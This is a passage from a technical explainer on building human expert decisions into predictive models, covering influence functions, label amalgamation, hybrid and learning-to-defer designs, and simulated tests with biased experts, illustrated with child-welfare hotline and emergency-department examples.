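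A developer can test values of γ₂ on simulated data, where the right answer for every case is known. A common measure for such tests is the AUC, or area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It is the probability that a model scores a randomly chosen case with the outcome higher than a randomly chosen case without it. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. Unlike precision at the top p%, the AUC does not depend on a cut-off.

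If the final model's AUC drops sharply when the developer lowers γ₂, the looser threshold is probably letting the dominant doctor's decisions into the set. The developer cannot run this check on real records, because they do not contain the right answers.

This doctor's prejudice is also easy to detect because it is extreme, only one doctor holds it, and the other doctors see enough women to push the prediction the other way. If the dominant doctor saw all the women, no other doctor's decisions would counter the prejudice, and it would have to be detected from the centre of mass. If several doctors shared the prejudice and divided the women among themselves, both summaries would show less sign of a problem. If all the doctors shared it, the women would belong in the high-consistency set by any measure of agreement.

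### Conditions on the method

The formula requires a twice-differentiable loss and an invertible Hessian. Logistic regression with a penalty on large parameters meets both conditions. The random forests that De-Arteaga and colleagues used in 2018 do not, because a decision tree's predictions jump between values instead of changing smoothly with its parameters.

The formula may not be reliable for neural networks. Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026), in *Under the Influence*, point out that it assumes the model is at a true minimum of its loss, where the loss curves upwards in every direction (a positive definite Hessian). Developers rarely train networks that far, and the loss often has flat or downward-curving directions. The standard fixes make the formula computable, but they change what it measures. Koh and Liang, however, reported that the estimates stayed informative when these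 assumptions failed. Developers can avoid the problem by using a simpler decision model for this step, even if the final model is a network.

Even where the formula is valid, it describes the effect of a very small change in weight, but an expert's whole caseload is a large part of the data. Koh and Liang found that the estimates closely matched retraining when they removed single training images from a logistic regression on handwritten digits. *On the Accuracy of Influence Functions for Measuring Group Effects* (Koh, Ang and colleagues, 2019) then studied the removal of large groups of cases. The estimated effects correlated well with the actual ones across a range of real datasets, but the errors in size could be large, and the theory did not guarantee that the correlation would hold elsewhere. *On the Accuracy of Newton Step and Influence Function Data Attributions* (2025) reports that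 the estimates tend to be too small, especially in models with many parameters.

The 2,000 calls show how serious this error can be. Removing the dominant screener's calls would raise the predicted probability from 3.8% to 80%, because only the other screeners' decisions would be left, but the influence of −0.036 implies a rise of only 3.6 percentage points. For each of the other 19 screeners, the estimate is almost exactly right. The formula therefore understates how dominant the dominant screener is. If the developer had retrained the model without each screener in turn and used the actual changes, the centre of mass would have been about 1.5 instead of 6. With only 20 experts, retraining 20 times is often feasible and would be a sensible check on the formula.

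Influence functions can also help find biased judgments when some trustworthy ones are available for comparison. Developers train language models on people's preferences between chatbot answers. *Understanding Impact of Human Feedback via Influence Functions* (2025) applied influence functions to these preferences and found that they detected labellers' biases towards long answers and towards flattering ones better than the other methods tested. But this required a specially built validation set for each bias, which a hotline could build from independent expert reviews of past files.

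### Why a case outside the set is not a disagreement

The method can identify cases on which experts agree, but it cannot show that they disagree on the rest. A predicted probability of 50% may mean that screeners would split evenly over the same call. It may also mean that they would all make the same decision, based on something the caller said that is not in the database. As with the two judges who each grant half of their cases, they could agree every time and the records would not show it. The decision model may also be too crude to find a pattern that exists in the recorded features.

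A case that fails the influence conditions is just as ambiguous. If one screener took nearly all the calls of some kind, the others might have made the same decisions, but the records contain too few of their calls to tell. A developer who trains on the primary label outside the high-consistency set therefore sets aside some sound and unanimous judgments along with the disputed ones. At a hotline, these sound judgments may cover many of the calls where listening to the caller matters most.

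## Ways to build human decisions into a model

A developer who wants to give past decisions some weight can use them as training labels, either for every case or only for those in the high-consistency set. Alternatively, the developer can build a system that consults a person about new cases as they arrive. These designs differ in how the developer can adjust the degree of deference and in which parts of a screener's judgment can affect the result.

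### A weighted mix of the two labels

The simplest design needs no estimate of where experts agree. The developer picks a weight w between 0 and 1 and trains one model on both labels at once. If the model gives a case the score s, the training loss for that case is

(1 − w)·ℓ(Y, s) + w·ℓ(D, s),

where ℓ is the log loss, which equals −log s when the label is 1 and −log(1 − s) when it is 0. Averaged over all cases with features x, this becomes −q·log s − (1 − q)·log(1 − s), where q is the weighted average of the two probabilities. Setting the derivative to zero gives s = q, so the ideal score is

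s(x) = (1 − w)·P(Y=1 | X=x) + w·P(D=1 | X=x).

This is the outcome model when w = 0 and the decision model when w = 1. A developer would get the same ideal score by replacing Y with D in each training case with probability w.

Suppose call A has a 0.30 chance of removal and a 0.40 chance of investigation, while call B has a 0.10 chance of removal and a 0.95 chance of investigation. Their scores are 0.30 + 0.10w and 0.10 + 0.85w. A ranks higher at w = 0.2 (0.32 against 0.27), but B ranks higher at w = 0.5 (0.525 against 0.35). The ranking flips at w = 0.20/0.75, or about 0.27.

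The two calls switch order at a low weight because their probabilities differ by 0.20 for removal and by 0.55 for investigation. If the decision probabilities vary more from call to call than the outcome probabilities do, a small w can reorder much of the list, so a weight of 0.27 does not mean that decisions determine 27% of the ranking.

Selective labels make the mix harder to apply at a hotline. If the developer trains only on investigated calls, D is 1 for all of them. Every score then becomes (1 − w)·P(Y=1 | X=x, D=1) + w, which ranks calls exactly as the outcome model does for any w below 1. If the developer instead uses D on every call and Y wherever it exists, the decisions get more weight than intended on calls that screeners seldom investigate. For example, if screeners investigate 5% of a certain kind of call, 100 such calls provide 100 decisions but only 5 outcomes. At w = 0.27,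 the decisions have a total weight of 27 and the outcomes 3.65, so the decisions get 88% of the weight instead of the intended 27%.

Training the outcome model and the decision model separately and averaging their scores avoids both problems. It also lets the developer change w without retraining anything. The outcome model still has to extrapolate to calls unlike any that screeners investigated.

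The mix is appealing because a single number adjusts the model smoothly from no deference to full deference. Its weakness is that the model defers equally on every kind of call, including those where the decision may have depended on who answered the phone.

### Label amalgamation

Label amalgamation limits deference to cases on which experts appear to agree. If A is the high-consistency set, the new label for a past case is

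Y^A = D if the case is in A, and Y^A = Y if it is not.

The developer then trains a single model to predict Y^A from the recorded features. This model can be of a different type from the one used to find the set, so tree-based methods are possible at this stage.

Suppose δ is 0.1 and calls like B pass the influence conditions. Of 100 such calls, screeners investigated 95, and about a tenth of those ended in removal. Amalgamation labels all 95 as 1. The other five drop out of training because they fall outside the set and have no recorded outcome. A flexible enough model would then score calls like B close to 1, while calls like A would stay at 0.30. The score for each kind of call therefore reflects either the decisions or the outcomes, not a mix of the two. The thresholds δ, γ₁, γ₂ and γ₃ control the degree of deference by determining how many cases take their label from D.

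A developer can also amalgamate only one of the two decisions. *Leveraging Expert Consistency to Improve Algorithmic Decision Support* suggests this when every case with Y = 1 belongs to the construct of interest but some cases with Y = 0 do too. For example, if every removed child was at risk and some children who stayed at home were also at risk, the label's only mistakes are at-risk children labeled 0. Using only the cases that experts consistently chose to investigate can correct those mistakes, because it only changes labels from 0 to 1.

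At a hotline, the calls that screeners turned away have no recorded outcomes, so only consistent decisions to investigate overwrite recorded outcomes. In a clinic that learns every patient's outcome, a consistent decision not to treat could also replace a correct label of 1 with a 0.

Because one model learns from both kinds of label, what it learns inside the set also affects its scores outside. The same paper illustrates this with artificial data in which the construct depends only on the feature X₂. Experts decide well in two of the three clusters of cases and are uncertain in the third, and outcomes are recorded only where the experts made the positive decision. A linear model trained on the decisions puts weight on both X₁ and X₂, while one trained on the recorded outcomes uses only X₁, the wrong feature. A model trained on the amalgamated labels recovers the dependence on X₂. This transfer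 can also do harm, because a shared error inside the set can spread to similar cases outside it.

### When amalgamation improves the labels

A theorem in the paper gives a condition under which amalgamation helps. If, inside the set, the decision matches Yc at least as often as the primary label does, then the amalgamated label is on average at least as close to Yc as the primary label:

if P(D = Yc | A) ≥ P(Y = Yc | A), then E|Yc − Y^A| ≤ E|Yc − Y|.

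The proof splits the error into two parts. Outside the set, the two labels are identical, so their errors are equal. Inside the set, |Yc − Y| is 1 when the label is wrong and 0 when it is right, so its average is the share of wrong labels. By assumption, this share is no higher for the human decisions.

Suppose there are 1,000 cases, with 300 in the set. The primary label is wrong for 140 of the 700 cases outside the set. Inside the set, the primary label matches Yc in 210 cases and the decision matches Yc in 270. Amalgamation therefore reduces the number of wrong labels from 140 + 90 = 230 to 140 + 30 = 170.

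The paper states the conclusion for cases with given features X, but the condition is an average over the whole set, so the conclusion follows only on average. Suppose 50 of the 300 cases concern families who recently arrived in the country. The label is right in 45 of these cases and the decision in 30. The condition still holds for the whole set, because the decision is right in 240 of the other 250 cases. But amalgamation raises the number of wrong labels for the 50 families from 5 to 20.

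The theorem is also about labels, and better labels do not guarantee a better model. The records cannot confirm the theorem's condition, so its practical use is in planning an expert review of past files. The review should measure how often the decision is right and how often the label is right, both inside the set and separately for the groups the agency is worried about.

### The hybrid model

A hybrid model keeps the two sources apart and chooses between them when a new call arrives:

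score(x) = f(x) if x is in the high-consistency set, and f_Y(x) if it is not,

where f is the decision model and f_Y is the outcome model. Nobody has decided the new call yet, so the test for membership can use only the predicted probability and the influence conditions. The developer can also retrain f_Y on past cases outside the set, which lets it specialise in the calls it will have to score.

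Call B would now score 0.95 and call A 0.30. As with amalgamation, the thresholds control the degree of deference. If f_Y was trained on all the recorded outcomes, the agency can change δ without retraining. The agency can also say which model produced each score, and errors in the decisions cannot affect the scores of calls outside the set.

The drawback is that a small difference in the chance of investigation can change a call's score sharply. With δ at 0.1, a call with a 0.91 chance of investigation and a 0.10 chance of removal scores 0.91, while a call with the same chance of removal but a 0.89 chance of investigation scores 0.10. Calls that screeners almost always investigate therefore outrank nearly all others. If they make up 10% of all calls, an agency acting on the top 10% would select almost only those calls.

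The hybrid suits an organisation whose users lack the expertise of the people whose decisions are in the data. For example, a leading hospital could train the model on its specialists' decisions, and smaller hospitals could use it for the kinds of patient on which those specialists agree.

### Leaving the consistent cases to people

A deferral model can use the same set in the opposite way, by giving no score inside it:

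output(x) = PASS if x is in the high-consistency set, and f_Y(x) if it is not,

where f_Y has learned only from cases outside the set. A larger set means more cases left to people. The usual reason for passing a case to a person is that the model finds it difficult. This model passes the cases that people seem to find easy.

If the people using the system are the ones whose decisions trained it, the final decisions will be much the same as with the hybrid. The decision model predicts their choice with a probability of at least about 1 − δ, so on most of these cases it would only repeat their own view. *Leveraging Expert Consistency to Improve Algorithmic Decision Support* gives this as a reason for withholding the score, since experts might mistake the repetition for independent confirmation. An agency that ranks calls must also decide where to place the unscored ones, because a scale like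 Allegheny's, which runs from 1 to 20, has no position for a call without a score.

### Standard learning to defer

The more common kind of deferral model learns for itself which cases to hand over. Let r be 1 if the model passes a case and 0 if it predicts, let m be the model's prediction, and let h be the person's. Written as a loss to minimise, the objective of Madras and colleagues is the sum over training cases of

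(1 − r)·ℓ(Y, m) + r·ℓ(Y, h) + r·γ.

The system's loss is the model's error when the model predicts, and the person's error plus a fixed penalty γ when it passes. The size of γ controls how much the model defers. If the person's error were the same on every case, the total loss for passing would be constant and the method would reduce to rejection learning. Madras and colleagues allow the person to use information Z that the model isn't given. The model can't determine Z for a new case, but it can learn for which values of its input X the person tends to do well.

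Mozannar and Sontag (2020), in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, worked out the best possible rule when the loss is simply 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one. With a cost c for asking the expert, and the screener's decision D standing in for the expert's prediction, the rule is to hand over a case if

P(D = Y | X=x) − c ≥ max{P(Y=1 | X=x), P(Y=0 | X=x)}.

The right-hand side is the accuracy of the model's best guess, so the person must beat it by at least c.

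Errors counted as 0 or 1 change in jumps, which makes them hard to minimise directly. Mozannar and Sontag's solution treats PASS as an extra class alongside the ordinary labels. The model outputs a probability for each option, and training minimises

−log p(Y) − 1[D = Y]·log p(PASS),

where 1[D = Y] is 1 if the expert was right and 0 otherwise. With unlimited data and a flexible enough model, the most probable option is the one that the ideal rule (with c = 0) would choose. A further setting, α, multiplies the first term on cases where the expert was right. An α below 1 gives the model less reason to learn those cases and so encourages deferral.

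Training the predictor and the hand-over rule together matters when the model is simple. Mozannar and Sontag describe a population with two groups. The expert is always right on the larger group, and a straight line can separate the labels only in the smaller one. A linear model trained alone is fitted to both groups and may fit neither. With joint training, the larger group can be handed to the expert, and the model can fit the smaller one well.

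### Why the yardstick matters

Every version above scores the person's decisions against Y. Suppose the county knew the outcome of every call, including those that screeners turned away. Out of 100 calls like B, 10 would end in removal, and screeners investigate 95. The model's best guess is "no removal", which is right 90 times. The screeners' decisions can match the outcomes at most 15 times, when they investigate all 10 removal cases and turn away five of the others. With these rates, the rule would not hand calls like B to screeners whatever extra information they had, even if all 95 families they investigated needed help.

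Out of 100 calls like A, 30 would end in removal, so predicting "no removal" for all of them is right 70 times. Screeners investigate 40. If what they hear on the phone leads them to investigate all 30 removal cases, their decisions match the outcomes 90 times, and the rule hands these calls to them. With c = 0.25, the rule would keep the calls, because 0.90 − 0.25 is below 0.70.

Standard learning to defer may therefore rely on the screeners for A and never for B, whereas label amalgamation relies on them for B and ignores them for A. The standard method makes sense if removal is all that matters, because investigating 95 families to find 10 removals is then wasteful. Label amalgamation makes sense if screeners are responding to needs that the label doesn't measure, because the standard method would then override them where they agree most.

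Learning to defer does not require Y as the target. Mozannar and Sontag allow the loss for an expert's decision to be any function of the case, the target and the decision. An agency could use a recorded human-aligned outcome as the target, but that outcome would then no longer be an independent check on the model.

### Several experts, paid information and limited time

Recent work has extended the method to more realistic workplaces, such as those with several experts. Each expert j has a cost c_j(x, y), and the system chooses the option with the lowest cost. Mao, Mohri and Zhong (2025) note that the cost can be defined in different ways but is commonly 1 when the expert's prediction of Y is wrong and 0 when it is right. They cover one-stage training, which learns the predictor and the hand-over rule together, and two-stage training, which keeps an existing predictor and learns only who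 should handle which case. The two-stage version would suit an agency that already has a tool.

More experts can make the standard training method work worse. With one expert, Mozannar and Sontag's loss leads the model to output P(Y=y | X=x) divided by (1 + the expert's accuracy). Liu, Cao and colleagues (2026) point out in *When More Experts Hurt* that with several experts, the divisor becomes (1 + the sum of their accuracies). If two labels have true probabilities of 0.7 and 0.3 and each expert is right 80% of the time, the model should output 0.39 and 0.17 with one expert, and 0.041 and 0.018 with 20. The second pair is so close together that a small estimation error can reverse their order.

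Liu and colleagues demonstrated the problem on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. They added simulated dog experts, each 85% accurate on five kinds of dog, 75% accurate on other dogs and guessing on everything else. Accuracy fell as they added experts, even though extra experts cannot make an ideal system less accurate. Their remedy counts only one expert per training case. Among the experts who were right, it chooses the one the model currently favours most.

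The available staff also change, and their reliability varies with fatigue. *Online Learning-to-Defer with Varying Experts* (Dang, Montreuil and colleagues, 2026) presents a method that updates after every case and chooses only among the experts available at that moment. It scores each expert on errors plus a consultation fee. It receives feedback only on whether the option it chose was correct, so it sometimes picks at random to keep learning about the others.

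A system may also choose what information an expert receives. *Consistent Learning-to-Defer with Expert-Conditional Advice* (Montreuil, Montreuil and colleagues, 2026) adds two penalties to the prediction loss, one for consulting the expert and one for obtaining the information. The system must choose both the expert and the information before seeing what the information contains. Suppose one screener has an error rate of 0.30 alone and 0.10 with a family's court file, and obtaining the file adds a penalty of 0.05. Another has an error rate of 0.20 with or without the file. If the penalty for consulting either screener is the same, the best choice is the first screener with the file, with a total of 0.15 before that penalty, although the second screener is better without the file.

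Expert time may be the scarcest resource when language models answer questions and people check some of the answers. Saketos, Réveillard and colleagues (2026), in *To Defer or Not to Defer?*, let the hand-over rule depend on the queue. A question goes to an expert if the model's accuracy at its current level of confidence is below

1 − M/c_e,

where c_e is the cost of a wrong answer and M is the cost of one more review, including the delay it causes for later questions. If a wrong answer costs 10 and a review costs 2, the model keeps questions on which it is at least 80% accurate. If a long queue raises M to 5, it keeps those on which it is at least 50% accurate.

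Their system estimates the model's accuracy only from the answers that experts check, which is another selective labels problem. To avoid trusting the model too soon, it starts with a pessimistic estimate and sends more questions for review until it has enough evidence. The method assumes that experts are always right. That is reasonable for the mathematics problems in its tests, but at a hotline it would take for granted that the screeners deserve deference, which is the question at issue.

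These extensions refine who should answer and at what price. In their usual form, they still score each person against a known target.

### Human judgment as an input

With deferral, either the model or the person makes each decision, without the other's information. *To Ask or Not to Ask* (Pugnana, De Toni and colleagues, 2025) shows how much accuracy this can lose. In its example, two yes-or-no facts together determine which of four labels is correct. The model receives one fact and the expert has the other. Either fact alone leaves two equally likely labels, so the model and the expert are each right half the time, and no rule for choosing between them can do better. A model that receives both facts is always right.

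They therefore train an enriched model, g(x, h), which takes the recorded features x and feedback h from a person. The feedback can be a prediction, a statement of confidence or a written report, and training determines how much it counts. To limit the demands on the person, the system requests feedback on at most a share β of cases, choosing those with the largest expected improvement over the ordinary model.

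Even a poor predictor can be useful in this way. In *A Query Is Not a Commitment* by Montreuil, Carlier and colleagues (2026), the system pays for an expert's answer and then adds a learned correction that depends on how far the answer is from the model's own. Under a standard deferral rule, a forecaster who is always three degrees too high but tracks daily changes well would count as unreliable. Subtracting three degrees would make their forecasts good. On four streams of test data, the method had a lower total cost, including fees, than seven methods that used the experts' answers unchanged.

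Alur and colleagues, in their 2024 paper, offer a way to find where a person's judgment adds something. They begin with a class of models that the organisation could realistically use, such as small decision trees. They then divide the cases into groups within which no model in the class can tell high-risk cases from low-risk ones. Formally, a group S is indistinguishable up to α if

|Cov(f(X), Y | X in S)| ≤ α for every model f in the class.

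Covariance measures whether two quantities rise and fall together, so a small α means that the models' scores barely help predict the outcome inside the group. Within each group, the developer then fits a simple regression that predicts Y from the person's judgment H.

The main theorem compares this regression with any model f in the class. Within each group,

squared error of the regression + 4·Cov(Y, H)² ≤ squared error of f + 2α.

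Suppose no model can separate 100 calls, of which 20 would end in removal. The best a model can do is score every call about 0.20, which gives an average squared error of 0.16. A screener marks 40 calls as worrying, including 16 of the 20 that would end in removal. The regression scores the marked calls 0.40 and the others 0.067, which reduces the error to 0.133. The covariance between the screener's mark and removal is 0.16 − 0.20 × 0.40 = 0.08, so the theorem guarantees a reduction of at least 4 × 0.08² = 0.026. The actual reduction is 0.027.

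The data determine how much weight the judgment gets in each group. If the judgment is unrelated to Y, its coefficient is zero. If a screener is reliably wrong about some group, the coefficient is negative and the judgment still improves the predictions. The developer chooses the class of models. A richer class extracts more from the recorded features and usually leaves less for the person to add.

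For the patients with gastrointestinal bleeding, Alur and colleagues used decision trees with at most three levels of questions. This reduced more than 5,000 possible combinations of patient characteristics to seven groups, few enough to evaluate the physicians' judgment separately in each group. A hospital could then ask for a physician's opinion in the groups where it helps and rely on the risk score elsewhere.

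A hotline could not use the screening decision as H. Outcomes exist only for investigated calls, so H would be 1 in every usable training case and the regression could not estimate a weight for it. The county would have to record a finer judgment before the decision, such as a rating of concern from 1 to 10. Even then, the regression would weight the rating only by how well it helps predict Y, so it would discount concern about families who need help but rarely lose their children.

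### Shared aims and private knowledge

A screener may have a goal that the label doesn't measure or information missing from the database. No design uses both equally well.

| Design | Where the human judgment comes from | Can it reflect aims that Y leaves out? | Can it use what only the person on the case knows? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted mix | All past decisions | Yes | No |
| Label amalgamation or hybrid | Past decisions in the high-consistency set | Yes | No |
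| Deferral on the high-consistency set | A person, on new cases in the set | Yes | Yes |
| Standard learning to defer | A person, on new cases where people predict Y well | Only on the cases it hands over | Yes |
| Judgment as an input | A person, on some or all new cases | Not if the target is Y | Yes |

Label amalgamation works on calls where the recorded features are enough to predict the screeners' decision. If screeners almost always investigate reports of drug use by parents of infants, the database already has the features needed to identify those calls. The amalgamated labels add the screeners' view, which the database lacks, that such families need a visit whether or not removal is likely.

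When unrecorded information sways the screeners, the call usually falls outside the set. For calls outside the set, amalgamation trains on Y, as the outcome model does. *Leveraging Expert Consistency to Improve Algorithmic Decision Support* therefore concludes that its methods neither reduce nor worsen the risks of missing information. The deferral version is a partial exception because it leaves some new cases to a person who may have that information.

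In the database, the call about the child locked in a cellar resembles calls that screeners almost never investigate, so an amalgamated or hybrid model would give it a low score regardless of what the caller said. A deferral model based on the high-consistency set would give it no score, and the screener would decide from the conversation. A model that took the screener's rating as an input could raise the score if high ratings on such calls had predicted the outcome in the past. In Allegheny County, the screener can send the call for investigation whatever the score, but with an amalgamated or hybrid model, the screener would be overruling a score based partly on colleagues' past decisions.

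## Testing the methods where the truth is known

Nobody recorded the construct of interest, Yc, for any hotline call, so researchers can't use the hotline records to tell which of these designs comes closest to it. To measure that, they have to create cases in which they decide who needs help, hide the answer during training, and use it only to grade the result.

The same difficulty arises wherever the right answers usually come from experts. *A Mathematical Framework for Combining Decisions of Multiple Experts*, a 2012 study of malaria diagnosis from images of blood cells, had no true labels because the experts under study would normally have created them. The study therefore tested its method on simulated experts.

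### A simulated emergency department

The July 2022 revision of *Leveraging Expert Consistency to Improve Algorithmic Decision Support* uses real patient records and simulated experts. The records come from a database of emergency-department visits on PhysioNet, an online library of medical data. The database covers about 425,000 stays at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center between 2011 and 2019, and includes vital signs and notes from triage.

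The primary label, Y, is whether the hospital admitted the patient. The construct of interest, Yc, is whether the patient needed care. In the simulation, patients needed care if they were admitted, in pain, or over 65. The label is therefore wrong only for patients who needed care but were not admitted (Y = 0), such as an 80-year-old whom the hospital sent home.

The human decisions, D, come from 20 simulated experts, not the hospital's doctors. The researchers generated these decisions by fitting a decision tree to true need and then adding errors and prejudices that varied by scenario. They graded every model by its AUC against Yc.

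This "true need" is a definition rather than a medical finding. The simulation can test whether a method recovers a need that the label omits, but not whether hospitals should treat everyone over 65.

### Good labels from experts with a poor record

In one group of scenarios, the experts were imperfect but had no prejudice against any group. The 2022 revision reports these results:

| Model | AUC against true need |
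|---|---|
| Outcome model | 0.796 |
| Decision model | 0.43 to 0.55 |
| Standard learning to defer | about 0.77 |
| Hybrid model | about 0.80 |
| Label amalgamation | about 0.86 |

Given one patient who needed care and one who did not, the outcome model ranks them in the wrong order about 20% of the time, and amalgamation about 14%. The improvement came from expert decisions that were, overall, about as informative as a coin toss.

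An invented example shows how this can happen. Suppose 50 of 100 patients need care, and 20 of those 50 are older patients whom every expert treats. Experts treat the other 30 patients in need only 30% of the time, and they treat the 50 patients who don't need care 70% of the time. A decision model that learned these rates would rank the 20 older patients first, the 50 who don't need care second and the remaining 30 in need last. Its AUC would be 20/50, or 0.40, which is worse than guessing.

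But the near-certain decisions are all correct. Only the 20 older patients enter the high-consistency set. If the hospital sent all 20 home, amalgamation corrects 20 wrong labels. The experts' bad decisions do no damage, because they vary from patient to patient and amalgamation uses the recorded outcome for those cases.

The malaria study also got good labels from weak experts, but its method needed several opinions on each case. In each of eight trials, nine simulated experts judged the same cells, and their average accuracy ranged from 55.7% to 81.5% across the trials. Even when the average was below 60%, the combined labels could be more than 95% accurate. A simple majority vote among nine independent experts, each right 60% of the time, would be right only about 73% of the time, so the algorithm's method of weighing the answers improved accuracy a lot. With one decision per case, amalgamation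 cannot average out errors and has to leave out the doubtful decisions.

The hybrid model also used consistent decisions but barely improved on the outcome model, probably because it cannot apply what it learns from the experts to similar patients outside the high-consistency set. For example, if experts always treat older patients with a fast pulse but only sometimes treat those with a normal pulse, an amalgamated model can raise its scores for both groups, while the hybrid raises them only for patients with a fast pulse.

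Standard learning to defer, which scores the experts against admission and not against need, came out slightly below the outcome model.

### When outcomes are missing as well

The hospital's records show whether it admitted each patient, which makes the task easier than a hotline's. An appendix to the 2022 revision therefore adds selective labels, so the training data include the outcome only for patients whom the simulated experts selected. Amalgamation's AUC fell only slightly, to between 0.83 and 0.85, while that of standard learning to defer fell to between 0.47 and 0.60.

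Amalgamation is partly protected because the experts' consistent refusals to treat provide labels for patients who would otherwise have none. Their consistent decisions to treat still identify patients whose need the label misses.

The collapse of standard learning to defer makes sense given what it has to learn from. Every case with a recorded outcome has D = 1, so the expert counts as right exactly when Y = 1. Let q be the chance of admission among selected patients with some set of features. Under the training loss that Mozannar and Sontag proposed, the ideal outputs for "admitted", "not admitted" and PASS are then in the ratio

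q : (1 − q) : q.

PASS ties with "admitted" whatever the features. The data contain no refusals, right or wrong, so the model cannot learn where the experts judge better than it does. A system that hands over cases on this basis may give many of them to experts who do no better than chance. Other versions of the method use different losses, but their training data also lack refusals.

This comparison is more relevant to a hotline. It also shows that a flaw in most real records affects the two methods very differently.

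### When the experts share a prejudice

*Using machine bias to measure human bias* (2024) proposes a way to measure bias in human decisions and tests it in a simulated hospital. Unequal treatment of men and women is a realistic test because research cited in the paper shows that they receive healthcare of different quality. The simulations include several forms of prejudice against women. In one, a doctor sees nearly all the women and treats none of them.

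Amalgamation had an AUC of 0.80 to 0.82 when only some experts had the prejudice, or when experts turned women away only some of the time. The requirement for near-certainty explains much of this resilience. If half the experts turn away every woman and the other half treat 60% of them, the decision model predicts a 30% chance of treatment for women. That is far from certain, so the women stay outside the set and keep their recorded outcomes.

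But most of the benefit also disappears. The outcome model had an AUC of 0.795 in these tests, so amalgamation was ahead by at most about 0.025, compared with about 0.06 when the experts had no prejudice. When experts disagree about women, the method cannot learn from them which women the label has missed.

When every expert turned away every woman, amalgamation fell to 0.602, far below the outcome model. The decisions about women passed every test of agreement, so every woman entered the high-consistency set with the label 0, including those the hospital had admitted.

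A rough calculation suggests that women account for nearly all of the loss. Assume that half the patients are women, that women and men need care equally often, and that the model keeps an AUC of 0.86 among men but gives every woman the same score, below that of any man. Now draw one patient who needs care and one who does not. There are four equally likely combinations:

- Both are men, and the model orders them correctly with probability 0.86.
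- The patient in need is a man and the other is a woman, so the model is always right.
- The patient in need is a woman and the other is a man, so the model is always wrong.
- Both are women, and the tie counts as half.

The average is (0.86 + 1 + 0 + 0.5)/4 = 0.59, close to the reported 0.602. A single AUC for all patients can therefore hide the fact that a model works well for men but is useless for women.

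For this reason the paper also reports results for women separately. Its "true negative rate" falls when experts turn away women en masse. But the true negative rate is usually defined as the share of patients without a need whom the model leaves unselected, so rejecting everyone raises it to 100%. The reported figure behaves like the negative predictive value, the share of rejected patients who had no need.

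Suppose 60 of 100 women need care. A reasonable model selects 50 women, of whom 45 need it. Of the 50 it rejects, 35 do not need it, so the true negative rate is 35/40, or 87.5%, and the negative predictive value is 35/50, or 70%. A model that rejects all 100 women has a true negative rate of 100% and a negative predictive value of 40%. A reader who took the paper's label literally would expect the figure to rise in the worst scenario. The negative predictive value is the more useful measure because it shows what share of the women turned away should have received care.

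A developer could have avoided the failure by amalgamating only consistent decisions to treat. Only these decisions meet the condition for amalgamation in the simulation, because every admitted patient counts as needing care. The developer would then never replace a 1 with a 0, and the women would keep their recorded outcomes. This protection disappears under selective labels, because if the experts turn away every woman, the records contain no outcomes for women.

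Withholding the patient's sex from the model would not fix the labels either. The model would blend false zeros for women with better labels for men who have similar vital signs, and could underestimate both groups' need. Simulation is a good way to study this choice. Mhasawade, D'Amour and Pfohl (2024) used it to examine how including group membership as an input affects fairness, measured against both a proxy label and the unobserved label of interest.

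### A warning sign in the selection rates

On real data nobody can calculate the AUC against Yc, so a developer needs a sign of trouble that does not depend on it. The paper's candidate is the change in the selection gap between groups. Here the gap is the share of women the model selects minus the share of men, and the developer subtracts the outcome model's gap from the amalgamated model's:

change = (women − men, after amalgamation) − (women − men, outcome model).

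If the outcome model selects 30% of each group and the amalgamated model selects 1% of women and 60% of men, the change is −0.59.

The change was −0.104, −0.186 and −0.210 in the scenarios where amalgamation worked despite the prejudice, and −0.588 in the one where it failed. A change that large, against a group that experts were already suspected of neglecting, would give a developer good reason to stop and review the decisions. The calculation needs only the two models' selections and the patients' group membership, so selective labels do not prevent it. A hotline could make the same comparison by race.

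These figures do not establish a safe limit, however, because they come from a handful of scenarios with one kind of prejudice, and none falls between −0.210 and −0.588. The size of the shift also depends on how many patients the model selects and how many are in the high-consistency set. If the agency can select only 5% of patients, even a model that rejects every woman may produce a small shift.

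A large shift can also be a correction, as in the healthcare costs example. Conversely, a prejudice may not show up in the comparison if it has already distorted both the outcomes and the decisions, because both models will then underserve the same group and the gap may hardly change.

The check also works only for groups that someone examines. A developer who compared women with men would learn little about experts who consistently turned away patients with poor English. A small shift therefore doesn't prove that the decisions are fair, but a large one is a reason to have independent experts review the affected cases.

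### How much the design decides the result

According to its abstract, the 2025 journal version of *Leveraging Expert Consistency to Improve Algorithmic Decision Support* finds that the approach predicts better than learning from either outcomes or decisions alone. The simulations support this in the scenarios where the experts' agreement is mostly well founded, but not in the one where all the experts share a prejudice.

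The favourable results depend heavily on how the researchers built the experts. A tree fitted to true need will correctly identify most of the need that the label misses, unless a scenario adds errors that prevent it. The experts therefore already have the knowledge that amalgamation is meant to extract. The gains show that the method can find such knowledge among many poor decisions, which is a real achievement, but they are not evidence that call screeners or doctors have it.

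Tests that combine real records with invented parts often have this limit. *Position* (2025), a paper on testing methods of causal machine learning, points out that such data inherit biases from the models fitted to them and from the experts' assumptions behind them. *Position* (2026), which argues that every ground truth is a human construction, holds that users must know how synthetic data were generated to understand the data's limits.

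Two features of the simulated hospital probably make the task easier than a hotline's. The hidden need follows a simple rule about pain and age, which a tree can learn easily and experts can apply uniformly. A family's need for help is less clear-cut, and fewer calls may produce near-certain decisions. The simulated experts also draw their basic judgment from the patients' data, whereas screeners respond to what callers tell them.

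A more demanding test would gradually make the experts' consistent decisions worse until amalgamation lost its advantage over the outcome model. Based on the theorem on amalgamated labels, this would probably happen near the point where those decisions become less accurate than the recorded label. In the scenario with universal prejudice, suppose again that 60 of 100 women need care and that the hospital admitted 30 of those 60. The recorded label is right for 70 women and the experts' decision for only 40, so amalgamation doubles the number of wrong labels from 30 to 60.

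An agency could run this test on its own records before adopting the method. It would keep the real features, define several plausible versions of need, and simulate experts who recognise different shares of that need. If amalgamation helped only when the experts were right about nearly all the hidden need, the agency would want strong evidence from a review of past files. If it still helped when they were right about slightly more than half, a smaller review might be enough.

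## Reading the trade-off from precision curves

Outside a simulation, true need is not recorded, so a developer cannot compute an AUC against it. The developer can still check each model against several recorded outcomes that reflect different parts of the need. At every cut-off, precision curves show the share of selected cases that had the outcome used in training, the share that had each held-out outcome, and how these shares change as the model relies more on human decisions.

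### Drawing the curves

The developer needs a test set of past cases that played no part in training, with the primary label and at least one human-aligned outcome recorded for each. The procedure is then:

1. Train one model for each degree of deference, using the same training cases.
2. Score every test case with each model.
3. Rank the cases from highest score to lowest, separately for each model.
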